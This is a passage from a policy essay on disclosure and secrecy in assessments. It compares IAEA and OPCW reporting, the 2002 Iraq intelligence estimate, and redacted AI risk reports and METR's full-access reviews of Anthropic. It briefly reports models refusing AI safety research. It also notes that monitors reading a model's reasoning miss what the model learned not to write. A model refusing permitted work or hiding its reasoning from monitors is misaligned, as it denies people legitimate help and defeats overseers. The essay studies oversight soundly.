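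Countries are free to publicize a good result. Rasheed (2026), in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, reports that the United Arab Emirates received the broader conclusion for the fourth year in a row, and quotes its nuclear regulator saying that this reflects well on the country.

### The reports on Iran

The IAEA's reports on Iran name facilities and give quantities to a tenth of a kilogram. The Board asked for this level of detail in November 2025, when it requested that the agency report the locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium before each quarterly meeting.

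The IAEA's report of 4 June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began attacking its nuclear sites. That included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60% in U-235, the form of uranium that bombs use. The IAEA counts 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so Iran had enough for about ten if it enriched the material further (440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6).

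Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kg. The agency worked out the rest of its figures from Iran's declarations, earlier inspections and the plants' past operating records. It says it cannot provide any information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts. Iran had 22 declared nuclear facilities, but inspectors entered only one site during the reporting period, the Bushehr power plant. The most precise number in the report was therefore a year old, and quoting it without the date makes it look like a current measurement.

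The IAEA sets goals for how often inspectors should check different kinds of material, about once a month for highly enriched uranium that could be used directly in a weapon. The IAEA (2025) explains that the longer it cannot verify Iran's stock, the greater the risk that it cannot give any assurance about it. A conclusion can therefore become out of date even if nobody finds anything wrong.

The June report was labelled "For official use only". On the date of the report, ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities in Iran* (2026) described its contents and called it confidential. The Board lifted the restriction six days later. Something similar had happened with the September 2025 report, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which is now on the agency's website.

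The press also saw the latest report on 13 November 2026, the day the agency sent it out. The agency is "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025 but has not let inspectors see, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran says talks on inspections cannot go ahead while the United States threatens to attack its nuclear sites, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*.

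An important document that goes to well over a hundred governments will probably leak. Formal release still lets readers check press accounts against the full text. Anyone who plans to put a hazardous detail or a developer's name in such a document should assume that it will become public within a day.

The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, complained that the restricted June report had much less detail on the location of the enriched uranium than the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, had given in media interviews. Grossi may have had good reasons to leave details out of the report, such as being less sure of some of them. But an assessor whose chief reveals more in interviews than it puts in its reports will find it hard to keep track of what it has already disclosed.

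Grossi handled another confidential document more carefully. In September 2025 he signed an agreement with Iran on how inspections would resume. He told the Board that the text was "not a public one" because it dealt with carrying out safeguards, then described it in general terms (IAEA, 2025).

Iran has complained for years that the reports contain confidential technical information that its agreement protects, but the agreement lets the agency give specifics to the Board. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Governments could hardly take such a step based only on a standard sentence. The IAEA thus discloses very little about most countries and a great deal about the one where its checks have broken down. AI assessors could agree on a similar rule in advance, with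 a short standard conclusion for ordinary results and a detailed report naming the developer if it blocked access or failed badly.

### The OPCW's classes and the unnamed country

The OPCW classifies confidential information, in increasing order of sensitivity, as OPCW Restricted, OPCW Protected or OPCW Highly Protected. The class depends on how much damage disclosure could do to a country, a company or the OPCW itself, and on how much advantage it could give someone else. Companies are included because the OPCW also inspects ordinary chemical factories, whose owners have processes they want to keep from competitors.

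The Convention requires the OPCW to classify information by clear criteria that it applies uniformly. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* also requires the classification system to keep information confidential only for as long as this is justified. The OPCW (2017) has separate procedures for releasing classified information and for dealing with breaches. AI developers' redaction labels may give a reason, such as security, but they usually don't give a degree of sensitivity or a review date.

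The OPCW's best-known public figures are totals. Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and in July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that the last of these weapons had been destroyed. Its documents name seven of the countries but call the eighth only "a State Party", at that country's request. Outside experts have long identified it as South Korea.

Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000, together about 94% of the total. The other six countries declared roughly 4,600 tonnes. Someone could estimate South Korea's share by subtracting the other five countries' figures, collected from public sources. This does little damage now that the weapons no longer exist, but a pseudonym could not protect one country out of eight for long.

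The word "declared" also limits what the OPCW's conclusions cover. After Syria joined the Convention in 2013, the OPCW spent years investigating gaps in Syria's declaration and repeatedly concluded that it could not consider the declaration accurate and complete. In September 2017, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Less than six months later, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union was found in Salisbury, England.

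### Salisbury

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed on a bench in Salisbury. A police officer also fell seriously ill. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of Soviet nerve agents, and Britain asked the OPCW to check the result.

OPCW inspectors took their own samples from the city and from the three patients' blood. They sent these to designated laboratories, which must take part in regular proficiency tests to keep that status, according to WFUNA's student guide, *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025).

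The OPCW published its summary on 12 April. It confirmed Britain's findings about the identity of the chemical and added that the sample was very pure, but did not publicly name the chemical. The name and structure were in a classified report that went to the member states, including Russia.

Britain had already said publicly that the poison was a Novichok. The OPCW confirmed that claim without publishing a formula, so readers could combine the two statements to learn what the poison was. An AI assessor could confirm a developer's public statement in the same way, for example by saying that the assessor had reproduced a result without describing the method.

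The formula was not very secret, however. A chemist who had worked on the Soviet programme had published structures for several Novichoks in a 2008 book, and Russia's ambassador in London had told journalists that Britain had identified the poison as one called A-234. By leaving out the name, the OPCW at least avoided confirming which published structure was correct. Such confirmation could have helped someone trying to copy the attack.

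Two days after the summary, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed that a Swiss laboratory had also found traces of BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people but usually doesn't kill them. The OPCW replied that the laboratory had found a BZ precursor in a control sample that the OPCW had prepared to test the laboratories' work. Ordinary readers couldn't check either statement. But other governments had the full report and experts who could read it, so giving a false explanation would have been a considerable risk for the OPCW. Its reply also had to reveal part of its quality control, which it would presumably have preferred not to discuss.

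In July 2018 Dawn Sturgess died after using a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. The OPCW found the same chemical as in March, but wrote in its public summary that it could not determine from the impurities whether both samples came from the same batch. This disclosed nothing hazardous and told readers what the evidence could not establish. The OPCW did not name who was responsible in either summary. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it.

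### Navalny

In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia, and an air ambulance later took him to Berlin. A German military laboratory found a Novichok agent in his body, and laboratories in France and Sweden reached the same conclusion. At Germany's request, OPCW staff took separate blood and urine samples from him.

The OPCW's public summary in October again omitted the chemical's name and structure, but it was more informative than the one on Salisbury. It disclosed that the poison was not on the Convention's control list but was structurally similar to chemicals that members had added to it in November 2019, after Salisbury. Readers could look up those chemicals and get a fair idea of the kind of poison involved without relying on Germany's description.

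The OPCW could be more specific partly because its members had already published the new entries. The drawback was that a would-be poisoner could learn from the extra detail that an effective nerve agent existed outside the list. But governments needed to know this too, and the OPCW could hardly have explained the legal position without revealing it.

The OPCW had less physical evidence than in the Salisbury case. It had only traces of the poison from Navalny's body, so it could not comment on the poison's purity. Russia said its own doctors had found no such poison and complained that other countries were not sharing their evidence.

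### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a town near Damascus that Syrian government forces were about to retake from rebels. Local medics and activists blamed chlorine from cylinders that helicopters had dropped. Syria and Russia said the rebels had staged the scene. An OPCW fact-finding team reached the site two weeks later.

In its final report in March 2019, the team found reasonable grounds to conclude that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Its mandate did not allow it to say who had used it.

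Two months later a group of academics published an internal assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer. He thought the two cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than to have fallen from the air. More leaks followed, many through WikiLeaks. In an email from June 2018, a second inspector complained that an edited draft of the interim report misrepresented the evidence, partly by overstating how strongly the chemical traces indicated chlorine gas. According to notes of a meeting that month, toxicologists had considered the victims' symptoms inconsistent with chlorine. The critics alleged that managers had suppressed these doubts.

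The OPCW investigated the leaks and published its findings in February 2020. The investigators concluded that both inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality. They also found that Henderson had not been a member of the fact-finding team and had written his assessment without authorization or full information. The second inspector had left in August 2018, before the team did most of its analysis. Both men disputed the OPCW's description of their roles. The director-general, Fernando Arias, stood by the final report.

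The inquiry answered some of the allegations. If the team did most of its work after the summer of 2018, doubts from June 2018 are weaker evidence against a report from March 2019. But the inquiry was about the breach of confidentiality, and it did not examine point by point the dispute about the symptoms, the traces and the cylinders.

Outsiders could check part of the evidence. The final report has photographs, lists of samples and summaries of calculations by outside experts. Independent groups also built models of the buildings from videos and photographs, and concluded that the cylinders had probably come from the air. But the OPCW did not publish the experts' full calculations or the witness interviews, whose release could have put people in danger. Critics also point out that the report lists chlorine compounds in the samples without giving their concentrations, which are central to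 the second inspector's complaint.

In January 2023 a different OPCW team, with the power to identify those responsible, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders and killed 43 named people. The team also examined the claim that the attack was staged and found that the evidence did not support it. Syria and Russia rejected the report. The second investigation strongly supports the first because the team gathered and analysed further evidence, but it will not persuade anyone who doesn't trust the OPCW.

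The OPCW could have avoided some of the damage by acknowledging the disagreement in its final report and explaining why the team rejected the dissenters' reasons. Doing so would have required little or no confidential detail. Readers who learn of a dissent from a leak wonder what else is missing, even if the conclusion is correct. AI assessors face the same risk whenever staff who have seen the evidence disagree about a published conclusion.

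### Which of these supports AI assessments have

Fixed wording is the easiest feature of the IAEA's conclusions for AI assessors to copy. The IAEA uses the same few sentences every year, so readers can easily notice a change from "declared" to "all", or to no conclusion. AI assessments have nothing as stable. Anthropic's verdicts on novel weapons kept the same form through 2026, but the company had rewritten the threshold they were based on. An outside assessor could write three or four standard conclusions before its first round of tests and publish what each one requires.

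AI developers have only some legal duties to declare. California, for example, has rules on incidents and internal use, and the EU requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. An assessor that depends on voluntary access sees only the models a developer chooses to submit, so it can at most conclude that every *submitted* model met a standard. That is weaker than the IAEA's "declared", because a country that leaves something out of its declaration breaks the law.

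AI assessors most resemble the inspectors when they make their own measurements. Britain's AI Security Institute attacks models' safeguards itself rather than relying on developers' scores. Its results are harder to interpret than a weight of uranium, because the time needed to break a safeguard depends on who is trying and what they know. The results also go out of date quickly. If a developer withdraws access, the institute has no equivalent of the IAEA's Board, which can refer a case to the Security Council, although Iran's case shows that even a referral may not get inspectors back in.

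The biggest difference is who else reads the evidence. Russia received the classified report on Salisbury and had both the expertise and the motive to find a mistake in it. An AI developer and a friendly government may each see the full findings on the developer's model, but neither has much reason to object if the published conclusion is too favorable. A rival developer would have the motive and the expertise to find such an error, but the assessor has promised to keep trade secrets from rivals.

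## Restricted annexes and reviewers who see the full evidence

An assessor that can't publish its evidence can still show it to a few people who promise to keep it secret. It can put the evidence in a restricted annex, a separate part of a report that goes only to named recipients, who usually have a decision to make, such as whether to restrict a model. Or it can invite a full-access reviewer, an outsider who reads the unredacted evidence on behalf of everyone who can't and reports publicly on whether the conclusions follow.

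Black boxes in a redacted report show readers where text is missing, but readers may not know that a restricted annex exists. For example, the assessor of the four developers could publish 20 pages about safeguards and send the government five more with names and scores, without mentioning those five in the published report. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is an intermediate case, since its entry "[Appendix redacted]" shows that an appendix exists but not what it is about.

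### Who reads an annex and what they may say

Sending an annex to fewer recipients makes a leak less likely, but it also makes mistakes less likely to be found. An annex that goes only to D and a friendly government has no reader like Russia, which could search the OPCW's classified Salisbury report for errors.

The assessor should normally announce that the annex exists, how long it is and what it covers. Otherwise outsiders can't ask for it, or notice if it never arrives. The assessor should also choose the annex's title carefully, because "Identity checks for biology questions" could identify the only company that makes such checks, while "Developers' names and scores" would not identify anyone.

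Recipients also need to know whether they may comment in public. If they can't even say that the public summary is misleading, the assessor can overstate its case and the people who have seen the evidence can't correct it. A reasonable minimum is to let each recipient say publicly whether the summary is fair, without explaining why.

The annex should also have a release date, or an event that triggers its release, such as D's repair of the fault. Without one, it stays secret until someone asks for it and argues successfully for its release.

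### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

In early October 2002, days before Congress voted on war with Iraq, American intelligence agencies produced a classified National Intelligence Estimate of more than 90 pages on Iraq's weapons and a much shorter public white paper on the same subject. Officials had begun the white paper in the spring, before anyone asked for the estimate, and then adapted it to match the estimate. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two documents in a July 2004 report.

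| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes | "We judge that" Iraq has continued them | Iraq has continued them |
| Chemical weapons | Little specific information, but probably at least 100 tonnes and possibly as much as 500 | Probably a few hundred tonnes |
| Biological weapons | Iraq could deliver them by bomb, missile, sprayer or covert operative | The same, "including potentially against the US Homeland" |
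| Aluminium tubes | The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that they were for enriching uranium | "Some" specialists disagreed |
| Drones | Air Force intelligence doubted that their main purpose was to spread chemical or biological agents | No mention of the disagreement |

The committee concluded that the agencies had misrepresented their judgements to the public by removing the caveats. Secrecy can't explain why they cut "we judge", because keeping those words would have revealed nothing secret and would have shown readers that what followed was an inference. Secrecy was a better argument for leaving out the admission about chemical weapons, which could have shown Iraq how few sources the agencies had. But the agencies should then have made the rest of the sentence less confident.

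The words about the US homeland are worse, because somebody added them. The agencies said elsewhere in the estimate that Iraq would probably attempt attacks on American soil if it thought the regime was about to fall, but they rated their confidence on that question as low.

Members of Congress could read the estimate, but the *Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators had read beyond its five-page summary. Those who did could not describe the classified dissents to voters. At the committee's urging, the CIA released a few more judgements on 7 October, including that Iraq seemed to be holding back from terrorist attacks on the United States for the time being. In July 2003, four months after the invasion, the White House published extracts that included the dissents.

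An accurate summary would still have repeated the estimate's errors. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion, and the committee concluded that the agencies' own evidence did not support most of the main judgements. But the dissenters were right about the tubes, and probably about the drones, so the public missed some of the best analysis in the document. An AI assessor can reduce the risk of a misleading summary by having someone who didn't write it check each sentence against the annex. Anyone who dissents in the annex should also get to approve the public sentence about that dissent.

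### Fuller documents for regulators

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI creates something close to a restricted annex for each of the most capable models. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted report on each model's risks, normally by the time they put the model on the market. They publish only a summary, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks. The summary can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

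GovAI considers these reports broadly similar in content to Anthropic's risk reports, which the company publishes with redactions. If a developer publishes no such report, the AI Office may therefore hold by far the best account of the risks from that developer's models. The Commission can also act on what it reads, since EU law lets it restrict a model or take it off the market. But officials have to protect trade secrets, and no outsider can compare the public summary with the full report.

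California's confidential channel for risks from internal use gives the state less information, because developers send only summaries of their assessments. Officials could therefore be misled in the same way as readers of the white paper. According to the text in Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the public-records exemption covers these summaries too. The clause that lets officials pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the Legislature, the Governor and federal agencies doesn't mention the summaries. The public knows that they exist and roughly how often they arrive, but the act provides no obvious way for anyone outside the office to learn what is in them.

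### External review under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the most detailed published terms for a full-access review. The reviewer receives the risk report within a week of the company's board receiving it and has 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic can withhold only information that it can't legally share or that it must withhold to preserve its legal right to confidentiality. The reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve the choice. Reviewers can't publish confidential information but can otherwise criticize the report and the company's conduct.

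The reviewer also has to say whether the stated reasons for the redactions are right, whether the balance between secrecy and openness is reasonable, and whether any redaction is material to its disagreements with the report. That last test is too narrow, because redacted evidence can also be the reason a reviewer agrees. It is even more important for readers to know when this happens, since they would otherwise assume that the public evidence was enough to persuade the reviewer.

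As far as is publicly known, the policy has not yet required such a review, so the reviews so far seem to have been voluntary. A model crossing the threshold for automated AI research could trigger a required review, but Anthropic says none has. The Next Web noted after the August 2026 report that the Trust had not asked for a review either.

Whether an outsider must check the company's report depends on the company's own judgment about the threshold, and outsiders doubt that judgment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying she thinks Anthropic has already crossed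 its threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Requiring a review of every heavily redacted report would be simpler.

### What METR could publish

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports several times since 2025, and the terms have changed between reviews. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model in ways that would make its written reasoning look misleadingly innocent. METR could publish the questions but not the answers.

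It could still tell readers about one important correction. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction matters because people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning will miss anything it has learned not to write down.

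METR also disclosed the limits of its review. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the new model, and it could interview only one employee to see whether the company's answers matched what staff believed. One interview is a weak check, but disclosing it lets readers take that weakness into account. METR also said that it relied on redacted information when it agreed that the conclusion covered a second model, Claude Opus 4.1.

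In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted all five redactions but disputed some details. It thought that one passage Anthropic had withheld as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of another with little harm. METR also dropped several objections after private explanations. One concerned why Claude Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did, and Anthropic told METR something about the cause. Readers know that Anthropic gave an explanation but can't judge it for themselves.

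The same review shows that evidence left out of a report can go unexamined. METR judged the five marked gaps, but not whether Anthropic should have included the other information it had shared privately. A company that expects a strict review of its redactions has some reason to leave sensitive material out of the draft.

METR found a small version of the Iraq problem in spring 2026. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) called this inaccurate because Anthropic's private account showed that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question.

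METR had also seen the survey form, on which the lowest possible answer was "<50% chance". If the other 15 had all thought the chance was 40%, their answers would have been the same as if they had all thought it was zero. Nobody without the survey could have told readers this, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

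A second gap between the public and private versions was in the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company added "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public sentence was defensible, since Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it omitted a caveat about the number that defines the company's threshold, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

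### From a veto to redactions

Anthropic could veto METR's early reviews outright. It still could in October 2026, when *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed the veto and reported that the company had made no redactions. The veto was less dangerous than it sounds, because in at least the two earlier reviews of 2026 METR could say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have asked why if one had never appeared.

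That month Anthropic announced a different arrangement, under which a METR team gets much the same access as employees. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

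The power to redact can be nearly as strong as a veto. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

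The evidence readers could see was mainly an analysis of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate from those scores as 1.9 times the earlier rate of progress, but reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Because that range is so wide, the hidden evidence matters a great deal. METR staff had spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and taken no payment, so their judgement deserves some weight, but outsiders cannot test it.

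Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. METR's wording is more cautious, since it thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz also suggests that Congress should demand the full report. The redacted material would then become something like a restricted annex for readers who can legislate.

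Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on opaque judgement because auditors work well when there are settled standards to audit against, and nobody yet has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. This is the best objection to full-access review. Two careful researchers can interpret the same test of a model's intentions very differently, whereas an accountant and a sceptical reader would probably agree on a count of cash. Reviewers can still catch a miscounted survey, but for the larger judgements they should push to publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other researchers can disagree with them.

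### A federal test with an unpublished method

The US government has restricted even its method of assessment. By August 2026 the White House had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for testing the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, but it did not plan to release the details, according to Semafor. It was asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release.

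Safety advocates criticized the secrecy, and Semafor's columnist pointed out that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. The columnist thought the government had little to hide yet, because the science was so young, and that its real aim was to learn early what new models could do. Some of that knowledge could help with offensive cyber operations, which a government would want to keep private anyway.

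The government has good reasons to withhold the test questions and the attacks. But if the whole method is secret, the public learns almost nothing from hearing that a model passed, and officials could lower the standard between one model and the next without anyone noticing. When Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons, critics could object because both wordings were public. The government could publish which models it tests, which abilities it looks for, and what happens if a model does badly, without helping an attacker or letting developers train for the test.

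### What a full-access reviewer should publish

Suppose a reviewer reads the confidential evidence behind D's claim that it has repaired its safeguards and that the remaining risk is low. The reviewer should publish what it saw, what D refused to show it, whether the withheld material weakens the conclusion, and any dissent.

| Subject | Too vague | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer saw | "We had extensive access." | "We read the full report and 200 test transcripts, and interviewed four engineers." |
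| What D refused | "Some material was unavailable." | "D refused to show us its record of the March incident." |
| Effect of withheld material | "Our conclusions are unaffected." | "The public evidence alone would not convince us that the repair works." |
| Dissent | "The team broadly agreed." | "One of our five reviewers thinks the risk is moderate." |

The reviewer has to distinguish evidence it saw but can't publish from evidence it never saw. It can judge whether the unpublished evidence strengthens or weakens the conclusion, but it never saw the March record, so it should lower its confidence and explain why it asked for that record.

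D might object that even a sentence about how hidden evidence affected the conclusion reveals something confidential. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. D and the reviewers can agree on a few standard sentences before the review starts, such as "we rely on evidence that readers cannot see" and "we would reach the same conclusion without it". D would then have to accept whichever one turned out to be true.

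The contract must also let the reviewer disclose that D refused something or blocked publication. More than one person should see the evidence. In 2025 Anthropic at first limited its draft to a small team within METR, so most of the team's colleagues could not check the team's reasoning. If at least two reviewers record their verdicts separately, the public can learn whether they agreed.
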